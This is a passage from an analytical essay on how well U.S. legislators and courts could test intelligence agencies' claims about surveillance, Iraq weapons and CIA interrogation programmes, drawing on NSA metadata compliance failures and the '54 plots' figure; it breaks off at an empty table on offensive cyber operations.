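Officials explained the programme's end in broadly the same way as the senators. A spokesman for the director of national intelligence, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *NSA Collected U.S. Email Records In Bulk For More Than Two Years*, attributed the decision to an "interagency review". The programme ended because it "had not met operational expectations", according to what appears to be a government court filing quoted by emptywheel.

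Savage (2015), in *File Says N.S.A. Found Way to Replace Email Program*, later reported a fuller explanation from a report by the NSA's inspector general, which *The New York Times* had obtained through a lawsuit. The report listed four reasons for ending the programme. The government had blacked out three, and the fourth was that "other authorities can satisfy certain foreign intelligence requirements" that the programme was meant to meet.

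The NSA had two other ways to get similar information. It could collect data in bulk from cables abroad, which often carry Americans' emails. The agency had long barred its analysts from using Americans' data gathered this way, but it lifted the ban in November 2010. A 2008 law also allowed it to target foreigners' communications from inside the United States without individual warrants, including their emails with Americans. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official in the intelligence director's office, told Savage that after the 2010 change it was "no longer worth the effort" to collect the metadata at home under the court's restrictions.

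Wyden and Udall's doubts about the word "unique" were justified. The NSA had opened up an alternative source three months before officials repeated, in February 2011, that the intelligence was not otherwise available. But the senators' questions may not have ended the programme, since the NSA had its own reasons to drop it. The analysis of Americans' email contacts continued using other sources, with less supervision by the FISA court. It is not publicly known whether the senators understood this in 2011. Legislators also need no technical training to ask what will replace a programme, but they will get a useful answer only if officials are willing to give one.

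### Time, staff and a track record

Wyden and Udall had advantages that the Gang of Eight often lacks. They sat on a full committee, whose cleared employees could read documents and follow up on answers. They could also compare notes with each other and return to the subject after an unsatisfactory reply. They had much of a year to do this, while the leaders who met in the Situation Room in March 2004 had an afternoon. *Wyden, Udall Question the Value and Efficacy of Phone Records Collection*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, says that by 2013 the two had spent "years examining" secret collection under the Patriot Act.

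The two senators' statements do not describe what their staff did. If a staff member with a technical background found the weakness in the agency's evidence, the case partly supports hiring expert staff and is weaker evidence of what untrained legislators can do alone.

They could also reasonably ask how often the programme had helped, because the NSA had been collecting internet metadata, with interruptions, for about ten years. A member who hears of a new sabotage plan the night before it starts can still ask about alternatives and how confident the planners are, but has no results to compare with their predictions.

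Some restricted briefings concern operations already under way, though. By March 2004 the NSA's warrantless programme was almost two and a half years old, and Cheney said he had told the leaders what it had achieved. Inspectors general later found that most of its leads had no connection to terrorism, as WBUR (2009) reported. The programme may still have been useful, since one good lead might outweigh thousands of bad ones. But even without staff, a politician can ask what proportion of leads came to anything and understand the answer.

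### What plain questions cannot test

Legislators can usefully ask whether a programme has helped, and how often, because a poor answer is easy to recognise. Asking what a system collects is less reliable, because a false answer can sound exactly like a true one. The email programme is also an example of this.

The FISA court had specified which categories of metadata the NSA could collect. In July 2010, Judge John Bates recorded in *Memorandum Opinion* the government's admission that the NSA had "exceeded the scope of authorized acquisition continuously" over years of collection under the court's orders. The Benton Institute's *Surveillance Court Judge Criticized NSA 'Overcollection' of Data* says the agency struggled to gather details such as senders and recipients without also collecting other information. An email's addressing details travel over the network with the rest of the message,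 so equipment has to pick out the permitted parts and discard everything else.

Suppose a senator had asked in 2006 whether the NSA was collecting only the categories on the court's list. An official who believed that the equipment worked as intended would have said yes, and no follow-up question about sources, alternatives or confidence would have revealed the mistake. To find it, someone had to compare a sample of what the NSA had stored, item by item, with the court's order. A senator could have demanded that check, but would have had to think of it first and then find someone able to do it.

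This also weakens the argument that accepting a risk is a political decision. Wyden and Udall could test the claimed benefit of the email programme, but a politician deciding whether that benefit justified the intrusion also had to know how large the intrusion was. Anyone who relied on the court's list to make that decision before 2009 was weighing the benefit against less collection than was taking place.

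## The view that incentives and withheld information matter more than expertise

Some critics of intelligence oversight think legislators know little about surveillance systems mainly because they have little to gain from learning. A senator who demanded a check of the NSA's stored email records against the court's list, for example, would have taken on months of work that voters could never hear about. These critics also think that the few legislators who do learn can still judge only what officials let them see.

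### What members gain from learning

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that electoral incentives weaken Congress's expertise in intelligence, drawing on interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff. She described three ways Congress can acquire expertise: voters can elect people who already have it, members can build it up over years on a committee, or committees can hire staff who have it. She found all three weaker in intelligence than in other fields.

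Zegart compares intelligence with farming. A senator from Iowa learns about crop subsidies because farmers there vote based on them, and farm groups supply information for free. No state has a similar bloc of voters who care how the NSA sorts its records, and a member who mastered the subject could not tell constituents about it. Hayden told Zegart that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on an intelligence committee.

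Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that began in 2009 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. On the armed services committees, typically a third of members or more have had military experience. Members of the intelligence committees also stayed for less time. Zegart counted those who served on a committee for at least five two-year Congresses between 1975 and 2008:

| Committee | Senate | House |
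|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

These figures partly reflect term limits. The House limited ordinary members of its intelligence committee to four terms, so hardly anyone could reach five, and the Senate had its own limit until 2005. Zegart answers that the two chambers wrote these rules themselves and kept them for decades against repeated advice, because the limits let members move on to committees that do more for their voters. She rejects the usual defence, that limits stop members growing too close to the agencies, because the armed services committees face the same danger and have no limits. But the Senate eventually abolished its limit, which fits poorly with her theory that members like having one.

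Staff did not fill the gap. The Senate committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee grew by 59 per cent. One intelligence committee staffer estimated that fewer than half the members came in to read the classified material, which they could read only in a secure room.

The data fit the Gang of Eight less well than they fit the committees as a whole. The House later exempted the chair and senior minority member from its term limit, so the House committee leaders who attend restricted briefings can serve as long as their parties keep them there. The figures also don't measure technical training, since a former CIA officer may know a lot about recruiting agents and nothing about computer networks.

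Zegart also thinks expertise matters. She doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive branch briefed Congress fully and immediately on everything, because "briefings are only as good as the questions asked in them". Her argument supports the claim that incentives explain the shortage of expertise, but it counts against the claim that withheld information is the main problem.

### Members who take the trouble anyway

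Some legislators do this work without an electoral reward. Zegart acknowledges that personal interest or presidential ambition can motivate them, since a reputation in national security can help a presidential candidate. Wyden and Udall spent much of 2011 on a secret programme they could not mention to voters. A few legislators also have technical experience. The Intercept's *Lobbyists for Spies Appointed to Oversee Spying* (2015) describes Representative Will Hurd, who had worked on offensive cyber operations at the CIA and then helped to build a cybersecurity company.

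Scandal can prompt a whole committee to act. In December 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. That inquiry led to a much larger one, which the committee approved 14 to 1 in March 2009, according to the Congressional Record (2014).

Zegart's argument describes a tendency, with a fair number of exceptions. But scandal usually motivates legislators after the event, and some legislators have more conviction than others, so it is a matter of luck whether anyone in the Gang of Eight has Wyden's patience.

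### Iraq in 2002

Members did show interest before the Iraq war. In September 2002, while Congress debated the use of force, several members of the Senate committee asked the intelligence agencies for a formal joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. The CIA delivered the classified version on the evening of 1 October, and the committee held a closed hearing on it the next day.

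Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in the lighter atoms a bomb needs. The rotor has to be light and very strong. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a hard aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there.

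According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 inquiry for President Bush, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, agreed and judged the tubes a poor choice for rocket bodies. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed with the Department of Energy.

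The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA treated the rocket explanation as a probable "cover story". After the invasion, American investigators concluded that rockets best explained the purchases and found no evidence of a centrifuge programme that would have used the tubes.

The October estimate recorded the dissents from Energy and State, so anyone in Congress who read the classified text could find them. NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* reports that several senators asked about the estimate's qualifications at the closed hearing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials arguing for war played down the dissents. A senator who relied on what those officials said would therefore have been more confident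 than one who read the estimate.

Even a careful reader might not have changed position, because the Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but still believed, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from that wider conclusion.

Senator Bill Nelson of Florida had a stronger complaint about a different claim. His Senate speech, *New Information on Iraq's Possession of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Nelson, 2004), described a classified briefing he received before the vote to authorise the war. Officials told him that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could deliver them to American cities by drones launched from ships off the Atlantic coast. Nelson voted in favour, and he said this information had weighed heavily with him.

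Nelson learned afterwards that there had been a "vigorous dispute" over the claim inside the intelligence agencies, including an outright denial that it was accurate. He did not name the dissenters, but the October estimate records one dissent from US Air Force intelligence, which did not believe that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to deliver such weapons. As with the tubes, the dissent was in writing, but nobody mentioned it at the briefing.

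Nelson estimated that about 75 senators attended the briefing, according to *Senator White House Warned of Iraq UAV Attack* (2003), so it was not restricted like those given to the Gang of Eight. Someone in a group that large might have been expected to know about the dispute and mention it, but this is less likely with only eight people.

It is not clear that the briefers were lying. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgements, and blamed poor evidence and poor reasoning. *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* (Aftergood, 2008) quotes Rockefeller, who presented the Senate committee's final reports that year, as saying the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsupported or contradicted. Both can be true, because the commission described how analysts reached their conclusions, while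 Rockefeller described how politicians used them. Either way, Nelson heard a contested judgement "as if it were fact".

### An expert in the room

Even if officials had said nothing about the dispute, an aeronautical engineer with the necessary clearances sitting beside Nelson could have asked how far the drones flew, how much weight they carried, how anyone would steer them from a ship, and how they would spread anthrax so that people breathed it in. The engineer could have taken vague answers as a warning.

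But officials were also making a claim about what Iraq possessed, and an engineer cannot tell from aeronautics whether a hidden fleet exists. The engineer might have made Nelson doubt the claim. Hearing that specialists inside the government flatly denied it would probably have had a greater effect, even without the engineer.

The tubes are a harder test, because the government's own experts disagreed. The CIA grew more confident when the Army's conventional weapons specialists said the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. A committee advised by a highly qualified rocket engineer could have received the same wrong answer. A centrifuge engineer from one of the Energy Department's laboratories would probably have got it right, but a member choosing an adviser beforehand could not have known which speciality would matter.

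An adviser of either kind could have helped by knowing whom to ask. Anyone familiar with uranium enrichment would know that the Energy Department employed the government's centrifuge experts, and would want their opinion first. A politician could find out most of this by asking who disagrees, but if the briefer evades the question or does not know the answer, neither the engineer nor the politician can get further without seeing the documents.

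An expert would therefore have improved members' odds of judging the 2002 claims correctly, more for the drones than for the tubes. Telling members about the dissent would have helped more, with almost no effort.

### Diane Roark and the NSA

Diane Roark had the knowledge the senators lacked. She worked for the House Intelligence Committee for 17 years, and from 1997 she followed the NSA's budget and operations for the committee's Republican majority. In Frontline's interview *Diane Roark*, she recalled thinking that the agency was "technologically adrift" as communications went digital.

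Hayden's answer was Trailblazer, a large modernisation project. Roark read the paper justifying it and told him at once that it would not work, because the NSA planned to convert its old analogue systems instead of starting again, as it needed to. She preferred ThinThread, which a small team under Bill Binney and Ed Loomis had built inside the agency. ThinThread handled everything from sorting intercepted data to reporting on it. It also encrypted Americans' identities until the FISA court issued a warrant, and logged every search so that misuse would leave a trace.

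Trailblazer's supporters said that ThinThread worked well on a small scale but would not work worldwide. NSA lawyers objected that it would process so much that too many Americans' communications would slip through. Roark disputed both points, but the NSA cancelled most of ThinThread and went ahead with Trailblazer, which it abandoned in 2006. Her prediction about Trailblazer was right, but nobody tested ThinThread at full scale, so her preference for it remains unproven.

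After September 2001, Binney told her that the NSA was using part of ThinThread to collect Americans' communications in bulk, without the encryption or the search log. She wrote a series of memos to Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, the committee's leaders, explaining the technology as simply as she could and urging them to insist on restoring both protections or stop the programme. She got very little response, and soon gathered that they had probably approved it already.

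In July 2002 she asked Hayden himself why the NSA had removed the protections. By her account, she had to ask about five times before he replied, "We have the power; we don't need them." She also tried and failed to reach the FISA court's presiding judge, the chief justice and the vice president's counsel.

That year she joined Binney, Loomis and their colleague Kirk Wiebe in a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste on Trailblazer. The government has withheld most of the inspector general's resulting report. In July 2007 FBI agents searched her house, looking for the source of the *New York Times* story on warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors never charged her, and the government eventually told a court that the case was closed.

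Roark had no power, but she understood the system well enough to name two safeguards and say what removing them would do. Goss and Pelosi could have pressed the White House, but they had promised not to discuss the programme, even with the member of their own staff who knew most about it. Roark thought they were also afraid, and said members feared being blamed if they restrained the NSA and another attack followed. That incentive is stronger than the indifference Zegart describes, and it would deter well-informed and ignorant members alike.

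Most of this is Roark's own account, given more than ten years later. Goss and Pelosi may also have stayed silent because they had read her memos and decided that the programme was worth the risk. Goss did respect her. The Federation of American Scientists' *Diane Roark and the Drama of Intelligence Oversight* (2011) records that he told the House in March 2002 that agency leaders recognised "her instincts and assessments are sound".

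Barbara McNamara, a former deputy director of the NSA, thought much less of Roark and said that she formed alliances with officials who "really believed in their own programs as being the best". This is a reasonable worry about any technical adviser. Roark learned about ThinThread from the people who had built it, who were competing with Trailblazer for money. Steven Aftergood, who had reported McNamara's criticism, later wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Another Word on Diane Roark and Intelligence Oversight* that intrusiveness was probably a virtue in Roark's job.

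A whole committee can be in Roark's position. In Congress, one set of committees examines programmes and another funds them. Zegart describes a spy satellite that could take pictures only by day and in clear weather, and whose cost had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice, with support from both parties, to end it. The appropriations committees, whose members had far less time to study the satellite, overruled the Intelligence Committee.

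### Six million pages

The destroyed videotapes led to an inquiry into the CIA's secret detention of suspected terrorists after 2001. The agency had used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding and keeping prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. Interrogation is not a technology in the usual sense, but the CIA claimed that it produced intelligence "otherwise unavailable", the same sort of claim the NSA made for email metadata.

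Briefings gave members little chance to test the CIA's claims about its interrogation techniques. The CIA first told the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders about the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. It did not brief the other members until September 2006, when it had already detained 117 of the 119 people it is known to have held.

The foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) describes how a small group of committee staff worked through more than six million pages of cables, emails, reports and interview transcripts from 2009 to 2012 at a site leased by the CIA. The staff took 20 of the successes that the CIA had cited most often and prominently, and traced where the information in each came from and when it arrived.

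The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed 20 examples of counterterrorism successes that the CIA credited to its interrogation techniques, and found all of them "wrong in fundamental respects". In some, the success had no connection to anything the detainees said. In the others, the agency already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before interrogators used the techniques. Checking the examples required access to records, patience and attention to the order of events more than scientific training.

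The CIA (2013) rejected much of this. Its reviewers went through the same 20 examples and concluded that the agency had described 11 accurately throughout. They admitted imprecise or mistaken statements in eight others, but thought these did not change the overall picture. In the remaining one, the agency had said several times that detainees' information "helped stop" an attack on the US consulate in Karachi, when the information had only revealed plotting that led the consulate to improve its security.

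The reviewers also criticised the committee's staff for interviewing nobody. In the CIA's opinion, the staff did not understand how analysts use intelligence. According to the foreword, interviews were impossible because the Justice Department was investigating some of the people involved, and the CIA would not compel them to appear. The staff instead used transcripts of interviews by the agency's inspector general. The CIA's reviewers, however, did not have time to check the full study.

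The two sides disagreed partly about what "otherwise unavailable" means. One of the 20 examples was the courier who led the CIA to Osama bin Laden. The committee pointed out that the agency had much of the critical information about him before any detainee in its custody supplied it. The CIA replied that until detainees put that information in context, the courier looked like many other associates of bin Laden. Records are better evidence of when the agency received a fact than of when an analyst would have seen that it mattered.

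The CIA conceded that it had never made a comprehensive analysis of whether the techniques worked. It said its past claims that it could not have got the information any other way were sincere but "inherently speculative", and that whether they were true was unknowable. Members had heard those claims presented as established fact for years, and they could not have learned from a briefing that no such analysis existed unless someone asked for it.

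The committee approved the study in December 2012, almost four years after President Obama ended the programme and nearly ten after the CIA last used waterboarding. Some of the records would have been useful much earlier. In 2002 Bob Graham, then still the committee's chairman, asked the CIA for more information. The agency did not respond, and its staff noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January.

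## Whether the briefers understood the system themselves: the NSA phone-records programme

In most of the cases so far, somebody in the government knew the facts that members lacked, and a franker briefer could have told them. Air Force analysts had written down their doubts about Iraq's drones, and people at the NSA knew that the safeguards Roark wanted were gone. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records is a harder case. For more than two years the agency gave a false description of the system to the court that supervised it, and the officials responsible apparently did not realise it was false. An honest briefer who shared their mistake would have given members a wrong answer even to a good question.

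### Daily records and contact chains

In May 2006 the FISA court took over approval of the telephone collection that President Bush had authorised in 2001. Telephone companies sent the NSA an electronic copy of their call records every day. Deputy Attorney General James Cole explained that these records held only metadata, without names or locations, at a July 2013 hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014).

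Nearly all of the phone records belonged to people whom the FBI was not investigating. The FISA court, formally the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009), later wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough reason to refuse the government's request. It had approved the collection because officials swore that the programme was vital to national security and proposed strict rules on who could search the records and how. The legal case for the programme therefore depended heavily on whether the NSA's software followed those rules.

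The most important rule was that analysts could start a search of the archive only from a telephone number that they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" to connect with particular terrorist groups. Once a number was approved, they could follow its contacts for up to three hops, one more than they had typically followed under the president's programme.

The extra hop greatly expands the search. If each number has 100 contacts and none overlap, the second hop reaches 10,000 numbers and the third reaches one million.

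People have contacts in common, so this figure is too high. But if only 30 of each number's contacts were new at the second and third hops, the third hop would still add 90,000 numbers (100 × 30 × 30).

At the same hearing Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee and supported the programme, read out an NSA statement that analysts had used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012. Those searches led to 12 reports to the FBI, which listed fewer than 500 telephone numbers. These figures make the programme sound small because they count only the starting numbers and the numbers reported to the FBI. On the more cautious assumption above, 300 chains could take in about 28 million numbers, or fewer if the chains overlapped.

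### The alert list

Analysts did not have to wait for a reason to search. The NSA had an automated system that told them when a number of interest appeared in the day's records. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), which includes a sworn declaration by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explains how it worked:

1. Counterterrorism analysts kept an "alert list" of foreign and American telephone numbers that interested them.
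2. As new records arrived each day, software compared them with the list.
3. If a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American one, or a listed American number with a foreign one, the system notified the counterterrorism staff.
4. If the listed number already had approval, the system could follow its contacts through the archive automatically. If it did not, a supervisor first had to decide whether it met the standard of suspicion.

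The NSA's staff thought the second step needed no approval. The court's order restricted access to "archived data", and within the agency that phrase meant records already stored in the analysts' database, not incoming records. An NSA lawyer accepted the procedures the day after the court issued its first order. Judge Reggie Walton later wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing when to archive records.

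The NSA gave the court yet another account. In its first report, in August 2006, it said that analysts checked each foreign number against the standard, and that if a number failed, "it is not placed on the alert list". It gave a similar description in every later report up to December 2008. But on 15 January 2009, 15,900 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, or 89 per cent, had not been approved. The NSA had been comparing unapproved numbers with Americans' call records every day since the court's first order.

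The totals in the reports were also wrong. The NSA told the court that the alert list held 3,980 phone numbers in August 2006 and 27,090 in November 2008. Both figures came from a different list, the "station table", which recorded past approval decisions, and counted only the approved numbers. A judge who asked for more detail about the 27,090 could have received a careful answer showing that every one had been approved.

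### Who knew what

The NSA managing attorney who drafted the first report misunderstood how the alert list worked. The attorney sent the draft to colleagues and asked them to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". The main reviewer on the operations side saw that the draft left out the unapproved part of the list but thought the lawyers' description was legally correct, and nobody went back to it afterwards.

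Alexander conceded in his declaration that the reviewers never fully understood what the others meant by the terms in the report, and that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. In October 2013 he gave senators a shorter explanation, calling the problem a discrepancy between the technical staff who had set up the list and the lawyers (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, 2018).

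emptywheel's *Keith Alexander's Ignorance By Design* is sceptical, pointing out that the admission about architecture comes in a passage about simple legal compliance. This is a fair objection. Nobody had to understand the whole system to know that the list contained unapproved numbers. The declaration names managers, lawyers and computer scientists who knew this, or may have known it, in May 2006, and five of them were on the distribution list for the reports to the court. The NSA's own inspector general had also suggested, a month before the first order, that the order should spell out the alert process. Staff did not take up the suggestion.

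The agency was careless, and it read the order in a way that suited it. But Alexander denied that anyone had meant to mislead the court, and Walton made no finding that anyone had. The people who knew what was on the list and the people who wrote the description mostly did not share what they knew with each other.

Later in 2006 the inspector general's office studied the programme's controls. Operations staff indicated to it in writing that the numbers on the alert list had been approved. The office's investigators worked inside the NSA, had the right clearances and already knew that the list existed, but they still received the wrong answer. A member of the Gang of Eight who asked the NSA's director the same question would probably have received no better an answer.

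The error eventually came to light after Justice Department officials asked about the alert list during a briefing and discussion at the NSA on 9 January 2009. Someone from the directorate that ran the list described how it worked. The officials realised this might not match what the NSA had told the court, checked by email, and reported the problem six days later. Justice Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, but as far as the NSA's records show, the matter never came up at any of them.

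So questions can uncover an honest mistake, but only if the person answering knows the relevant part of the system at first hand and the person asking knows what the agency has said about it elsewhere. In a restricted briefing, the speaker is often the agency's director, and members may have no earlier document to compare with what they hear.

### Errors that nobody knew about

Alexander ordered engineers to review the whole system. On 17 February 2009 the government told the court that an audit of searches since November had so far found no improper searches beyond those already reported. The next day the reviewers discovered that a second automated tool, whose name remains secret, had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. The government had described the audit's findings accurately, but no question on 17 February could have revealed what the second tool was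 doing, because the officials answering did not know.

Analysts could also break the rules unknowingly. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that lacked approval, "without being aware they were doing so". The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to these records deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version. Two others searched the records using another 280 unapproved numbers between December and January, apparently with the new version fully in place.

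Other repairs went wrong. When the NSA tried to rebuild the alert list in January 2009, staff loaded the wrong list, and the agency shut the whole process down. Walton also cited a separate case. At a hearing in August 2008, officials had told the court about filters meant to prevent overcollection, but the filter at one site had not worked since the site opened four weeks earlier. The NSA did not find out until January 2009.

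Walton concluded on 2 March that nobody inside or outside the agency could say with enough confidence whether it was following the rules. He let it continue collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved the particular search or there was an imminent threat to life. Before he would consider restoring normal access, he wanted sworn evidence that the agency had tested its repairs and that they worked.

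Congress probably heard the same mistaken account. The Week's *Can the NSA know what it's actually doing?* reports that the director of national intelligence said the NSA for some time did not clearly understand how this programme and the email-metadata programme worked. By that explanation, the agency misled both Congress and the court without realising it.

### The 2011 ruling on internet collection

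Two years later the court found that it had approved another system based on a wrong description. Bates (2011), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, considered collection under the 2008 law that lets the NSA target foreigners from inside the United States. One form, upstream collection, takes messages directly from the cables that carry internet traffic. It acquires "transactions", each of which can contain several messages, as when someone opens an inbox and the whole page loads at once. If one of the messages concerned a target, the NSA could acquire all of them, including messages between two people in the United States.

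The NSA acquired more than 13.25 million of these transactions in the first half of 2011, according to the timeline in emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013). The agency reviewed a statistically representative sample by hand to find out how many messages were wholly domestic, according to a Department of Justice letter to the court (2011). Reviewers still could not determine what 224 of the bundled transactions contained.

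IAPP's *NSA Gathered E-mails Prior to FISA Court-Ordered Revision* gives the resulting estimate as up to 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. That is about two for every thousand upstream transactions, so an honest official could work with the system for a long time and never see one. If the domestic messages were scattered evenly, a person reading 100 transactions at random would have roughly a four in five chance of finding none, and a person reading 1,000 would have about a one in eight chance.

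Bates wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court has been led to believe". He said this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. According to Lawfare, he found parts of the collection deficient under the statute and the Constitution, and gave the government 30 days to correct them.

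After the ruling, senators wrote to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, asking whether anyone had estimated how many American communications the NSA was collecting under the 2008 law, and whether any were wholly domestic. They said a rough order of magnitude would do. Clapper's reply gave no numbers, according to emptywheel's *The NSA Hides Its Domestic Collection by Refusing to Count It*. The court had an estimate for the domestic messages by then, so a lack of information no longer explained the missing figure for those messages.

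### The 54 plots

Outsiders could judge whether the phone records were useful more easily than whether the software complied with the rules. In 2009 Walton had doubts about the records' usefulness. By then the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports listing 2,549 telephone numbers, and the government cited three preliminary investigations that had resulted. Walton wrote that opening a preliminary investigation "does not seem particularly significant" by itself. He thought that after nearly three years the government should be able to explain what the programme had achieved.

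In June 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, officials began saying that NSA surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. A declassified chart placed 25 of them in Europe, 13 in the United States, 11 in Asia and five in Africa. The figure covered both the phone-records programme and the collection of foreigners' communications under the 2008 law. Someone who heard it during an argument about phone records could easily assume it referred to that programme alone.

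Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, asked for the classified list of cases in which the phone records had helped, and read it. At the hearing on 31 July he told the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, that "not by any stretch" could anyone get 54 plots from it. Inglis agreed that the phone records had not been critical in 54 cases, and under questioning he broke the figure down:

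| Number of cases | What Inglis said about them |
|---|---|
| 54 | Plots disrupted over the life of the two programmes |
| 13 | Those with a link to the United States |
| 12 | Those among the 13 to which phone records contributed |
| 1 | The case that came close to depending on phone records |

In October Alexander accepted Leahy's statement that the 54 were not all plots. He thought Inglis might have mentioned two cases that depended on the phone records, but in the transcript Inglis mentions one.

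The details of the cases matter more than the count. In 2009 Najibullah Zazi and others planned to bomb the New York subway. The FBI learned about Zazi because the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier abroad under the 2008 law. The phone records then supplied a number for one of Zazi's associates, Adis Medunjanin. Leahy asked whether the FBI had already known about Medunjanin, and its deputy director, Sean Joyce, said that it had, but not about that particular number. An official could truthfully say that the phone records had "played a role" in stopping the attack, although the role was small.

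The case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, came closest to depending on the records. The FBI had investigated him after a tip in 2003, found no link to terrorism and closed the case. In 2007 the NSA noticed a San Diego number in contact with someone in al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, and the FBI traced it to Moalin. A court convicted him of supporting terrorism, though the case did not involve a plot to attack anyone. He had sent the group $8,500, according to the think tank New America. It reviewed 225 terrorism cases and found that phone metadata had no discernible effect on preventing attacks.

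Clapper replied that foiled plots were the wrong measure, or at least not the only one, and proposed a "peace of mind metric". After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, analysts used these tools to check for a further plot involving New York and found none. Ruling out a threat can save investigators a lot of work. But an empty search is reassuring only if the archive is fairly complete, as Inglis acknowledged when he told senators that it needed "sufficient breadth". It is also hard to judge how much work the records saved, since the NSA and the FBI, as Alexander admitted, needed to keep better track of what their leads had produced.

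### The Board's review

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the cases one by one and published its findings in January 2014. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), by the Board's chairman, describes it as an independent executive-branch agency that weighs counterterrorism measures against privacy and civil liberties. The Board had access to classified documents and briefings.

The Board looked for cases in which the phone records had revealed an unknown plot, identified an unknown suspect or otherwise made a concrete difference to the outcome. It also recognised that the records could help in more modest ways, by adding leads about the contacts of people the FBI already suspected or by showing that a foreign plot had no American connection. The Board found examples of both, but judged that the leads mostly duplicated what the FBI had collected itself. It found no case involving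 a threat to the United States in which the programme had changed the outcome of an investigation.

Moalin's case came closest to being an exception. emptywheel's *Are Even the Basaaly Moalin Claims Falling Apart Now?* (2014) quotes the Board's conclusion that in one instance in seven years the programme had "arguably contributed" to identifying an unknown terrorism suspect. Even in that case, the Board saw reason to believe that the FBI "may have discovered him" without the NSA's help. emptywheel noticed that this wording could mean either that the FBI might have found Moalin anyway or that it possibly did.

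Two of the Board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that the programme's value could not depend only on whether it had already stopped an attack. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the programme in case it is needed, but officials had defended it with a list of past successes, and the list did not support their defence.

Members could therefore discover that the claim about 54 plots was false. Leahy needed the list and the persistence to ask what each programme had contributed to each case, but he did not need to know how the NSA stored its records.

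### Logs, code and test queries

The same approach would not have found the second search tool or the broken filter. When the briefers themselves are mistaken about a system, someone has to examine it to find the error.

The simplest check uses the system's own files and logs. Someone with both the alert list and the table of approved numbers could have found the problem on any day after May 2006 by comparing them, which takes little skill. Search logs can show which analysts used unapproved numbers, but a log is useful only if it covers every route to the data and someone knows to check it. The NSA's audit in early 2009 found the improper searches by two analysts but had not yet detected the second automated tool, which ran throughout the audited period.

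Finding every route requires access to the code and the design. NSA's *Business Records FISA Review* (2013) describes how a team of technical, legal and operations staff diagrammed the entire flow of data and checked each component against the court's requirements. This work is slow even for people who run the system. The government first notified the court of a problem in January 2009, and the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) on the completed review did not follow until August.

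A test query is quicker. A tester enters an unapproved number to see whether the system returns anything, or sends a known domestic message through a filter to see whether the filter discards it. The result shows what the system does, whatever its designers intended. Such a test could have caught the faulty filter on its first day, and repeating it after each repair would show whether the repair had worked. But it covers only the tools the tester knows about, so the diagram has to come first.

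An engineer briefed alongside Pelosi or Rockefeller would have known to ask for these checks, but could not have carried them out without access to the NSA's machines. The engineer would have had to wait for a report from the agency that had misdescribed its own system.

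## Whether effects can be predicted or checked: offensive cyber operations

When officials ask legislators to support an offensive cyber operation, they are mostly predicting how their code will behave on someone else's equipment, which they have seen only in part. The NSA's phone-records system, by contrast, ran on the agency's own machines, so an engineer with enough access could have found out what it did.

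An agency planning an offensive cyber operation has to predict that its code will reach the target, that it will do the intended damage and no harm elsewhere, and that nobody else will reuse it. A legislator with access to the agency's evidence could check some of these predictions much better than others.

| Prediction | Possible check beforehand | Possible check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
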